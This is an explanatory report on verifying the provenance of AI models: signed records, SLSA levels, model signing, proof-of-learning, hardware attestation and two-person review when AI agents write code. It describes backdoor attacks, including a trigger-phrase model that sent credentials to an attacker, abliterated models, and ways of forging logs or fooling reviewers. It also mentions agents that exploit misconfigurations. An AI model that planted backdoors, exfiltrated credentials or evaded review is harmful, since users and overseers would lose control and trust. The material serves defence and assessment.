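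If a customer hashes the weights file she downloaded and the result matches the hash the example company recorded, her file is identical to the one the company hashed. The match doesn't show who made the file. Someone who can replace the file on a download page can usually also replace the hash printed next to it.

A signature protects against that substitution. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a linked public key. Her software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, which anyone with the public key can check. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this content.

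A thief who steals a private key can make signatures that are just as valid as the owner's. A customer checking a company's signature also has to know from a separate source that the public key belongs to that company. The signer's computer sets the date in a signed record, so an assessor who needs to know that an approval came before a training run should get the time from a clock that the signer does not control. If somebody breaks the signing method, old signatures lose their value, so a company that wants its records to last for ten years should expect to sign them again.

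### Six records for one model

The example company could document one model with the following chain.

| Record | Main contents | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset manifest | The hash and source of every document, with the reviewer's dated approval | Dataset reviewer |
| Code version | Hashes of the training code and settings, with both approvals | Code server |
| Training job | Hashes of the manifest, code, settings and software that the job loaded, its start and end times, and the hash of each checkpoint it wrote | Training platform |
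| Checkpoint | The hash of the saved weights, and the job and training step that produced them | Storage system |
| Evaluation | Hashes of the model, test questions and evaluation code, with the scores | Evaluation system |
| Release | The hash of every file in the bundle and of the evaluation record | Release system |

Each record contains hashes of earlier records, so changing an early record creates a mismatch with later ones. If an employee deleted an embarrassing dataset from the manifest after training, the manifest's hash would no longer match the one in the training record. To hide the edit, the employee would have to forge the training record and every record after it, which takes several keys. If the company used a single key for all six records, anyone who stole it could forge all of them.

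The manifest is small. Each SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes for 260 million documents total about 8.3 gigabytes, plus the source information. The company can keep the manifest private and publish only its hash. An assessor who later sees the manifest can then confirm that it hasn't changed since the company published the hash.

The training platform should compute a checkpoint's hash as it writes the file, because small edits to stored weights can do a lot of damage. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent, one with a hidden harmful behaviour, by editing fewer than ten neurons. An edit made after the platform hashes the file can be detected because the file will no longer match its recorded hash. If the company hashes files only just before release, the recorded hash will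 be that of the altered model, so checking it won't reveal the edit.

Most real models need more than six records, because fine-tuning is a second training job with its own data and a reward model has its own history. A company that starts from another developer's published weights usually gets only the last link in that developer's chain of records. Researchers at F5 Labs, quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, said that developers of open-weight models mostly do not disclose their training data and that users have no guarantee of the training pipeline's integrity.

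### The release check, step by step

Suppose the example company wants to release a model as a bundle of 42 files. Its release program works backwards from the bundle:

1. The program checks the signature on the release record against the release system's public key, which it already holds.
2. It hashes all 42 files and compares each with the record. An extra file fails the check too, because a bundle can include code that runs on loading.
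3. It finds the evaluation record for these exact files, checks its signature, and confirms that the model passed the required tests on the approved version of the questions.
4. It finds the checkpoint record, and a training record from the training platform that lists the same hash among its outputs.
5. It takes the hashes of the code, settings and dataset manifest from the training record, and checks that each had its approvals before the job started.
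6. It releases the bundle only if every step succeeds, and logs the result either way.

The work is cheap. At two gigabytes a second, hashing a one-terabyte model takes about eight minutes.

Suppose the third step fails. The evaluation record covers weights whose hash begins with 5b20, but the hash of the weights in the bundle begins with 91fe. An engineer compressed the model after the evaluation, storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16, and her script wrote no record. She meant no harm, but customers would be running files that the company never tested. Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA warn in joint guidance, which Help Net Security summarised, that compression can weaken a model's built-in protections while leaving its performance intact.

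The company can repair this gap by compressing the evaluated checkpoint again as a recorded job and testing the result. It should not ask the engineer to write the missing record from memory, because nobody could later tell it apart from a record logged automatically.

Older gaps in the records may be impossible to fix. If nobody kept a manifest for fine-tuning data used eight months ago, the company may be unable to tell whether the surviving files have changed since. The company then has to retrain the model or release it under a written exception that describes the gap and names the person who accepted it.

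A badly written verification program may skip a missing record instead of rejecting the model, so an attacker who cannot forge a signature can delete the record. To test for this, an assessor can take a toy model with a complete chain of records and make three changes to each record, one at a time: removing it, altering it, and replacing it with the matching record of a different model. With six records that makes 18 attempts, and the program should reject all of them. The replacements are worth including because every signature in them is genuine, so a program that checks only whether signatures are valid will accept them.

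### Formats for the records

A company can use the format defined by in-toto, an open framework for describing the steps of a software supply chain, instead of inventing its own. An in-toto statement has a subject (the names and hashes of the files concerned), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself). In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, an issue filed with the model-signing project, ralphbean points out that a model signature, a build record and a bill of materials can all be in-toto statements with different predicates. A release program can then read all of them with the same code and match them by hash.

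The format does not make a record hard to forge. To make forgery harder, many software companies use SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which grades the systems that produce the records. Version 1.2, released in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), was still current in mid-2026. SLSA's *Build* defines the following levels for the build, the process of turning source code into a finished package:

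| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record shows how somebody built the package | Catches mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Exposes changes made after the build |
| L3 | The platform also keeps runs apart and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Prevents tampering during the build |

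The levels apply to machine learning if an assessor treats a training run as a build. At L1, a researcher could type the training record herself. At L2, the training platform signs the record, but it may still be easy to forge, for example if the researcher's script can read the platform's signing key. An assessor can test L3 by running a harmless job that looks for the key, and another that tries to write to a neighbouring job's files.

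A user who required a signed record from LiteLLM's own build platform would have rejected the packages from the March attack, which apparently never went through that platform. The same check would not have caught the October attack, because that version came out of the official pipeline and its record would have been genuine.

Version 1.2 also restored a track for source code. According to SLSA, the track's second level covers the history and provenance of changes, and its third covers the continuous enforcement of controls. SLSA's *Source* lists review by two trusted people as a requirement of the fourth. SLSA has no track for training data. A developer can list a dataset's hash among a build's inputs, but no level sets a standard for choosing or checking the data.

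### Signing models, and the public log

Signing a model differs from signing a program mainly because a model can consist of hundreds of very large files. OpenSSF Model Signing hashes every file in the model, writes each path and hash into a manifest, and signs the manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. To verify a model, the software first checks the signature and then recomputes all the hashes, according to the project's documentation, *Model Transparency*. The method works with any model format.

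Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first full version of the software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* in April 2025, and OpenSSF (2025) presented the specification that June. The latest version as of May 2026 was Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October 2025. Its listing described it as alpha software, meaning it was at an early stage of development. The format allows for more than file hashes, and the project's documentation mentions signing a model's descriptive information in the same way in future.

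A developer can sign with an ordinary pair of keys, with a certificate or through Sigstore, a free public signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account, such as a company email address, and receives a certificate that lasts only minutes, so there is no long-lived private key to steal. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the user verifying the model has to specify whose signature she expects and which login provider confirmed the signer's identity. If she doesn't specify the identity, a valid signature from anyone will pass.

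Sigstore also writes each signing event to a public log that only allows additions. Removing or changing an old entry would alter the log's published fingerprint. Each entry records a signing time that the signer did not choose. The example company can watch the log for signatures in its name that it did not make, which might be the first sign that someone has taken over an account.

A public log has a drawback for a developer with secret projects, because anyone can see from an entry that a particular account signed something on a particular day. The developer might keep its own log for internal checkpoints and use the public one only for releases. Its assessor then has to check who can rewrite the internal log.

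### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a model, that means its training datasets, any model it started from, and the software libraries it depends on. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, come from ordinary software and added support for machine learning models in 2023 and 2024, respectively.

In an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that both formats record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic verification, and that Sigstore signs files without covering the training data behind them. A company can easily address the first objection by putting its bill of materials in an in-toto statement and signing it. The second is more serious, because a signature on a bill of materials shows who wrote it, but a developer can leave out a dataset and still sign it. The example company's chain is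 stronger on this point because the training platform records which data the job loaded, so nobody has to remember to write it down.

An outsider can sometimes check part of a model's bill of materials against the model itself. *Models Don't Have Passports*, a paper from the network equipment company Cisco, uses NVIDIA's Nemotron models as a test case. Public documents show that some of these models, though released under NVIDIA's name, started from weights made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The paper's method compares the weights of different models to find close relatives, and a second method compares their behaviour. A match between the weights of two models would be good evidence against a bill of materials that listed no common ancestor.

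### How many models carry signatures

Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models. The number of users who verify the signatures may be impossible to count, because verification happens on the user's computer, where the developer cannot see it.

The indirect evidence suggests that both numbers are low. NVIDIA says that its NGC catalogue was the first major hub to offer cryptographic signing for the models it hosts. The main open-source tool was still labelled alpha in 2026. Meanwhile, in *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 study of backdoors, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has edited the weights to stop the model from refusing requests. Some of these altered models have been downloaded millions of times, and most come from individuals.

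Comparing an abliterated model's hash with the original's doesn't help, because abliterated models differ from their originals by design. The uploader's signature would show that nobody else had changed the model since, but this gives little assurance if nobody knows who the uploader is.

A company can at least measure how often it checks signatures. The example company's model-loading program could log whether it checked the signature on each load, so that the assessor can investigate the loads without a check.

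### What a valid record leaves open

On 16 October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance for companies that run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. For altered models, the guidance advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming by signature that the file is the one its developer published before testing what it does. The reason given is that "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". A company should record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk.

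The arithmetic supports that order. If a hidden trigger appears in one ordinary request in a billion, a million random test requests have about a 0.1% chance of including it. On 1 December, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests for model risks. It uses the same list of risks as the guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. Tests of this kind can measure how often a model answers harmful requests, but they are poorly suited to finding a phrase that only an attacker knows.

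The security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated the problem ten days before the guidance appeared, in *How abliterated models can get you pwned*. For less than $50, its researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba a little further training and planted a trigger phrase. The model issued the attacker's command on all 50 test prompts with the trigger and chose the right action on all 50 without it. When the researchers connected it to OpenAI's coding tool Codex, it sent a project's credentials to an outside server as soon as the trigger appeared. The model contained only a link to the harmful program, so whoever controlled the link could alter the attack months later without changing the weights.

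The demonstration shows that a careful buyer who ran the usual tests could easily accept such a model. It does not show that the model would go unnoticed in long use, because fifty clean results are consistent with errors on up to 5.8% of ordinary requests. Schneier (2026) commented in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* that AI systems are open to every supply-chain attack that ordinary software is.

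A signature check would have protected a user who wanted Alibaba's original model and got this one. It would do the same for a user who wanted an original model and got one altered by BadEngram, an attack by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe that Help Net Security also describes. BadEngram planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, and changing even one parameter gives the file a different hash.

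The check would not have protected anyone who knowingly chose the altered version, because the attacker could have signed his own work. It also would not stop an engineer at the example company from adding a backdoor through approved channels. If she submits a fine-tuning dataset with a few poisoned examples and the reviewer misses them, the platform can record the job correctly and the model can pass its evaluation. All six records would then be genuine, even though the model has a backdoor.

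A signer can also sign false information. For example, a signed evaluation record contains whatever scores the evaluation system sent to the signing program, and an administrator of that system could change the scores before the program signs them.

Provenance is more useful once somebody has found the problem by other means. If a supplier's dataset turns out to contain poisoned examples, the company can search its manifests and training records for the dataset's hash and list every affected model in minutes. Without those records, it would have to suspect all 14 of last year's releases.

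Examining the weights directly may eventually fill some of the gap. Microsoft found that frontier AI agents can identify the kind of abnormal weight edits it describes, which is encouraging for detecting small edits made by hand. Switching off a backdoor without knowing its trigger looks harder. Harabor and colleagues tried to do this in 16 backdoored models by adjusting their internal activity. A published method that does not need the trigger worked no better than random adjustments. An adjustment built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not have it.

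### Repeating part of the training

A training record is only as trustworthy as the platform that wrote it. An assessor who doubts the platform could repeat the training and compare the weights, but rounding differences make an exact match unlikely. So does a restart after a machine failure, which can change the order of the training data. Repeating the whole run would also cost as much as the original.

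In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a check that takes less computation. The developer saves checkpoints at intervals, together with the data used between them. A checker repeats the training for some of these intervals and accepts the log if each result is within a set distance of the recorded checkpoint. The main purpose was to settle who owns a model. A thief who had only the final weights would have no such log, and Jia and colleagues argued that faking one would take at least as much computation as honest training.

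About a year later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) refuted that argument in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. They showed that a forger can adjust the data until a training step leads from one chosen checkpoint to the next, using much less computation than real training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), who included several of the method's inventors, found forgeries that took even less computation and passed the check under many different settings. Their paper, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better theory of deep learning.

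Much of the trouble comes from rounding. Repeating honest training doesn't reproduce the weights exactly, so the checker has to accept small differences, and a forger can work within the same margin. A forger can also exploit a checker that always repeats the intervals where the weights changed most, by including a few genuine large steps and faking the rest.

The method in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) makes training logs harder to forge. The developer commits to the random seed in advance, so it cannot be chosen to suit a forgery. A model also does unusually well for a while on data it has just trained on, so a checker can test whether a checkpoint saw the data in the log. These checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time, though attackers had not yet had a chance to adapt.

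Work in 2026 has gone in two directions. OPEN-1B's exact replay needs no allowance for rounding, while SciCheck keeps one and also evaluates the run as a whole. Exact replay looks like the stronger evidence, but repeating only a sample of intervals can miss a small forgery. If a forger has invented a tenth of the 20,000 intervals in a log, repeating 29 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of hitting a fake and uses about 0.15% of the original compute. If the forger has falsified only one interval, for instance to slip in an altered checkpoint, the same check has a 0.15% chance of finding it.

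The developer must also hand over the log, or at least its hash, before the checker picks which intervals to check. Otherwise the developer could repair only those intervals. The checker also needs the training data, which the developer may not want to share and may have had to delete by then.

### Reports signed by hardware

Some processors can sign a report of the software they are running, a process called hardware attestation. The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key and a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip. When the machine starts a protected program, the chip hashes the software being loaded. A verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs the hashes together with that number and returns them, so the operator cannot reuse an old report. The verifier checks the certificate and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

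Hardware attestation could let the example company show that a genuine chip started a specific training program, not just that its own platform recorded the job. This would be most useful to outsiders who have no reason to trust the company's administrators. But the chip's report covers only what the chip measured. If the approved program reads the dataset's name from a settings file that the chip didn't measure, an engineer can change the data without changing the report.

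It also moves trust to the chip maker. Anyone who obtained the maker's signing keys could certify a chip that doesn't exist, and a verifier has to rely on the maker to announce which chips or software versions are no longer safe. A government might also compel a maker in its territory to cooperate. In 2025, several research teams showed that people with physical access to a server could use cheap equipment to defeat such protections on widely used processors, in some cases extracting the keys that sign the reports.

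Attestation protects well against a remote intruder or a dishonest cloud customer. Physical access is a serious weakness, however, because the developer often owns the machines or rents them from a company that wants to keep it as a customer. Attestation can serve as evidence against the operator itself only if it is backed by guards, cameras or seals that somebody else controls.

The standards are at an early stage. SLSA is drafting a track for build environments, and its *Current activities* lists hardware-level measurement and attestation among the track's requirements but warns that these may change significantly. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, September 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE, whose public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips. Such a demonstration can show that the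 verifying program accepts good reports and rejects bad ones. An assessor would still want to see a real machine load the weights with approved software and then fail to load them after one line of that software had changed.

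## Two-person approval when AI agents write and review code

A signed record can show that two accounts approved a change, but change approval is meant to stop one person from altering a training run alone. Auditors call the underlying principle separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. In a bank, for example, the clerk who enters a large payment cannot also release it. This also helps catch honest mistakes, because a second person may notice what the first overlooked.

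Two-person approval assumes that the company can identify two distinct parties, that they will not both misjudge the same change, and that someone is accountable for each decision. All three assumptions become doubtful when an AI agent writes a change and a person, a different model, or a copy of the same model approves it.

### Counting the parties

When people wrote all the code, a change at the example company involved three people, an author and two approvers. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to rewrite part of the data loader, approves the result and gets a colleague's approval. If the company treats the agent as the author, two people are enough. If it also accepts an approval from a reviewing agent, the engineer doesn't need a colleague's approval.

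Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied pull requests (code changes submitted for review) on GitHub. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' code received more or less independent review than people's code depended on whether the developer who invoked the agent counted as a reviewer or as the author.

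For a security control, the company should count the person who instructed the agent as the code's author. She decided what the agent should do, and she could have asked for something harmful. Her approval shows that she got what she wanted, so two other people must still approve the code.

The company also has to check who controls each account. If the agent works under the engineer's own login, the log doesn't show which changes are hers and which are the agent's. If she can start a second agent under another account and write its instructions, one person can make the decisions for both accounts. The attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October used stolen accounts in much the same way. An assessor should find out who can start each reviewing agent, choose its model or edit its instructions.

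### When reviewers miss the same faults

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful changes get past both (0.10 × 0.10). If the second reviewer misses 60% of the changes that the first one missed, 6% get past both (0.10 × 0.60).

Testing the reviewers separately would not reveal this. In the second case, the first reviewer misses ten of the 100 changes, and the second misses six of those ten and four of the other 90, for ten in total. Each has a 10% miss rate, and the overlap shows only when both review the same changes.

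In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) measured how often AI reviewers miss the same errors, using 150 errors planted in 30 texts and programs that a Claude model had written. A fresh session of the same model, without the original conversation, missed 94 of them. Another session of the Claude model missed 86 of those 94 (91%), while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed 65 (69%). GPT-5.4 was the better second reviewer in this comparison, though that may be because it was a stronger reviewer overall. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors, not significantly fewer than the 57% found by one review from each model.

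Song's evidence is fairly weak. Only ten of the 30 items were code, a program matched findings to errors, and the same-model results come from records that Song describes as unverified.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested only code, on 116 programming problems. The reviewing model read a draft without running it and returned a final version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 left 12 of its own 33 faulty drafts unrepaired, and Claude Opus 4.7 left seven of the same 33. Each model left seven of Claude's ten faulty drafts unrepaired. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's 106 working drafts, so a reviewer from another company can make the code worse. A reviewer that rewrites the code becomes an author, so somebody else has to check its version.

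Part of the overlap in mistakes comes from shared instructions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people had independently written the same missile-launch program, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. The 2026 study had various AI agents write 48 versions. On a million test inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A reviewer, human or AI, could easily misread an ambiguous request in the same way as the agent that wrote the code.

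Taking the majority answer of three versions still reduced the average number of failures in Ron and colleagues' study from 387 to 131 per million inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 12 models and 224 problems. Voting among five versions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. With versions from a single model, the share fell below 30%.

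Outside programming, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. This 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, so it cannot be used in the calculation above, which needs the share of one reviewer's misses that the other also misses. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A company therefore cannot assume that newer models will be more independent reviewers, although they will probably miss less.

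Models may be more likely than people to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting is very different from code review, but the gap is a reason to prefer pairing a person with a model rather than using two models.

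The example company could measure the overlap directly by planting harmless faults in agent-written changes and having both reviewers examine every change separately. It would need many faults, because only those that the first reviewer misses are informative. With 100 faults and a 10% miss rate, the first reviewer would miss about ten. If the second reviewer missed six of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for the overlap would be 26% to 88%. With 1,000 faults and the same miss rates, it would narrow to about 50% to 70%.

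All these experiments concern mistakes rather than deliberate sabotage. An attacker who finds wording that deceives one copy of a model can expect it to deceive another, so in an attack the copies may fail together almost every time.

### How carefully people review agents' code

Requiring a human approver adds little if people barely read what agents write. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' first and last tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

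Either habituation or better code would explain this pattern. All four main agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found that approvals rose with experience, but did not find the decline into lower-effort comments that it had predicted.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from AI agents. The difference from human-written code mostly disappears in projects that received both kinds, where people took part in reviewing 30% of the agent-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. However, about 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a test, compared with under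 2% on human-written changes. An assessor who counts comments as evidence of review would count those instructions too.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. The extra rounds could be due to more careful review or to worse code.

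These studies cover public projects, which may never have promised two approvals, and they count approvals and comments instead of faults that reviewers missed. They give the example company good reason to test its own reviewers, but not a miss rate it could use.

### Someone to answer for the change

A person named as the approver of a change can be asked why she approved it, and may lose her access or her job if she was careless or dishonest. A company can switch off or replace an agent, but this does not deter the agent's next version the way the prospect of dismissal deters an employee, so someone has to answer for the agent. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), open-source projects with policies on AI contributions generally allow such contributions but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability.

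The engineer who asks an agent to write code can be responsible for that code. When an agent approves the code, the company has to make someone else responsible for the approval, such as the head of the team that maintains the reviewing agent, because the same person should not answer for both a change and its approval.

To check who did what, an assessor needs more than the two names in an ordinary approval record.

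| Question | Record to collect | Finding that should worry the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent wrote or reviewed the change? | The agent's own account, its model version and the version of its standing instructions | The agent's work appears under an engineer's account |
| Under whose authority? | The request, who made it and when | A shared account started the job, and nobody knows who used it |
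| With which permissions? | The agent's permissions on that day, exported from the system that enforces them | The agent could approve changes or edit the approval rule |
| What did the approver see? | The exact version displayed, with any summary or AI verdict shown beside it | The approver saw only the summary that the writing agent produced |
| How long did approval take? | The times at which the approver opened the change and approved it | The approver never opened most of the files |

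An approver may review code less carefully and less independently if she sees an AI verdict of "no problems found" before she starts reading. Song describes an earlier pilot with AI reviewers in which later stages could see earlier conclusions and merely confirmed them. The company can avoid this by hiding the AI verdict until the approver has recorded her own.

Approval within seconds is a warning sign, but a long review time isn't evidence of a careful review, because the reviewer may have been doing something else for part of it. Time since submission is even less useful. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median wait rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because changes sat in a queue, while the number of comments fell.

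Tools for collecting such records are starting to appear. The TODO Group (2026) describes OpenFab, which signs a record of how an agent produced a change, keeps the agent's instructions in a versioned file and requires a set number of human approvals before the change is merged. The IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) addresses whether an agent's recorded output accurately represents what it did, but it is an Internet-Draft, a working document that was due to expire on 29 August.

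### What current standards require

SLSA's fourth source level requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, the line of code from which releases come. Each must be a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an AI agent cannot be either of them.

SLSA allows the two people to be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If the agent uploads its change under its own account, two people must review it. If the engineer uploads the agent's work as her own, only one colleague has to review it, even though the requirement doesn't ensure that she read it. The example company's rule is stricter because it always requires two people besides the author.

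Under the requirement, approval must also apply to the final version, so an agent cannot edit the change afterwards, and the system must show reviewers clearly what the change would do. But an organisation may grant a permanent exception to a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates software libraries, and let it merge changes that two people have not reviewed. SLSA defines such a robot as automation whose identity and code no single person can influence. A coding agent that follows one engineer's requests hardly fits the spirit of this definition. An assessor should ask for the list of exceptions and check each one against it.

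She should also look at the reviews themselves, because SLSA's machine-readable summary format for reporting source levels lists values only up to level 3.

AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, added requirements for coding agents in July 2026. A certificate issued before that month is not evidence that a company meets them. Even with a later certificate, the assessor has to check whether the requirements allow an agent, or the engineer who prompted it, to give one of the two approvals.

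### Whether an AI reviewer can be the second party

The practical case for accepting an AI reviewer is strong. Some of the developers quoted by Agarwal and colleagues argue that agents now produce code faster than people can review it, and that AI reviewers can take over. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, a Claude review of a GPT-5.5 draft added about 25 cents and 74 seconds per problem and repaired 26 of the 33 faulty drafts. A model reviews the last change of the day as carefully as the first. Nobody has shown that a hurried colleague with 30 changes to review does better than a model, and the experiments with voting suggest that a check is worth having even if it isn't fully independent.

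Other developers worry that people will stop understanding their own systems once they no longer review changes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI reviewers repeat the errors of the model that wrote the code when both come from the same model family, and that AI review is unreliable without a fixed standard that a machine can check, such as a set of tests. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models also systematically judge correct code to be wrong. An engineer who sees many false objections may learn to override every objection.

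Separation of duties raises another objection, which applies even to a very accurate AI reviewer. A dishonest engineer can submit a harmful change and reword it after each rejection. If each version has an independent 10% chance of approval, she has about a 90% chance of getting one through in 22 attempts. A colleague would become suspicious long before that. The company can reduce this risk by limiting attempts and sending every rejection to a person, but then it depends on a second person again.

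The case for AI review therefore supports using it to find faults, but not to replace one of the two people. The example company should run an AI review first on changes that can alter a training run, preferably with a different model from the one that wrote the code, and still require approval from two people other than the engineer who made the request. It could reasonably accept an AI reviewer as the second party for a correction to a help page, as long as the author cannot change that reviewer's instructions.

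An assessor can test the two-person rule by having an agent add a harmless comment to a training script. The code server should refuse the change if only the requesting engineer and the reviewing agent approve it, and accept it once two uninvolved engineers approve the same version.

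## Finding gaps: missing controls and untested assumptions

The example company could pass every test of its five controls and still lose its weights by a route that none of them covers. An assessor looks for such routes by doing a gap analysis. She lists the protections the company needs, then looks for evidence that each one exists and works. Any protection without that evidence is a gap.

### Four kinds of gap

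A control can be absent, designed wrongly, not operating or never examined. The example company might have one of each.

| Kind of gap | Example | How the assessor finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody controls which outside software libraries the training cluster installs. | She looks for a control against each threat and finds none. |
| Designed wrongly | The weekly permission review covers people but leaves out automated accounts. | She compares the rule with its objective. |
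| Not operating | Alerts about refused reads go to the mailbox of an engineer who has left. | She triggers an alert and asks who received it. |
| Never examined | The cloud provider has promised to encrypt the nightly copies of the weights, and nobody has checked. | She asks when somebody last tested it. |

A control that nobody has examined may work perfectly. It still counts as a gap, because the company has no evidence either way.

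An untested control is the easiest kind of gap to miss. A missing control shows up as a threat with no control listed against it, and a broken control fails when someone tests it. An untested control has a policy, an owner and an entry in the company's register, just as a working control does, and no test has shown a problem with it.

SANS, a security training organisation, gives the example of an analyst who searched web proxy logs, which record staff's web traffic, for file hashes. Such logs don't contain file hashes, so the search could never have found anything. The logging and the search tool both worked, but nobody had checked that the logs held the data the search needed. The empty result would have looked like good news to the analyst's manager.

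Summary figures can hide the problem too. Suppose a larger company has 60 controls, has tested 24 and has found three that fail. The pass rate is 87.5% (21 of 24), but managers may take it to be 95% (57 of 60) by counting the 36 untested controls as working. If those fail at the same rate as the tested ones, four or five more are broken.

AI models can now do part of the comparison. In August 2026 NIST published a draft guide to using them for this, summarised in MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*. With one sample prompt, the model sorts areas of a company's security policy into aligned, partially aligned, misaligned and not addressed. This could find missing controls quickly, but the labels describe documents, so a well-written policy that nobody follows would be labelled aligned. Another example also records gaps in interviews and evidence, which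 is closer to what an assessor needs. NIST stresses that none of the examples is an assurance method.

### Where the list of required controls comes from

The AI Controls Matrix gives the assessor one list, though much of its wording is too loose to test. Other catalogues add different things.

NIST SP 800-218A, by Booth and colleagues, extends an older NIST list of practices for writing secure software. Its additions include continuously monitoring development environments, protecting training and test data, protecting weights and settings, and checking data before use. It suggests a high, medium or low priority for each task, and archiving the files and supporting data for each release is rated low. The example company should rank archiving higher because an assessor who arrives a year later depends on the archive, though a low priority may be right for a developer's daily work.

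Booth and colleagues describe the guide as a starting point rather than a checklist. They ask developers to document which parts of a model the secure practices do not cover and which data is of unknown origin. If a company has done this, the assessor can start with a list of gaps that the company's engineers wrote.

The guide's examples of threats include poisoning, supply-chain attacks, weight theft and misconfigured data pipelines. They do not include a model that acts outside its test environment, which is understandable for a guide from July 2024. The assessor can address that danger with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices from NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. One of the ten is to validate and secure the monitors. The agencies also want companies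 to design controls that assume AI agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

NIST is also preparing overlays for AI. An overlay is a selection of controls from its general catalogue, SP 800-53, adjusted for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* states that the project changed its name from COSAiS to COSIS (Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems) on 20 October 2026. An executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI".

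So far the project has produced only a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline, in January 2026. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to issue drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027. No draft volume appears to have come out by early December. The volume for AI developers, IR 8605C, is fourth in the planned order. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it is meant to match the controls in SP 800-53 to the practices in Booth and colleagues' guide and in NIST's draft guidance on misuse. NIST does not require anyone to use the overlays.

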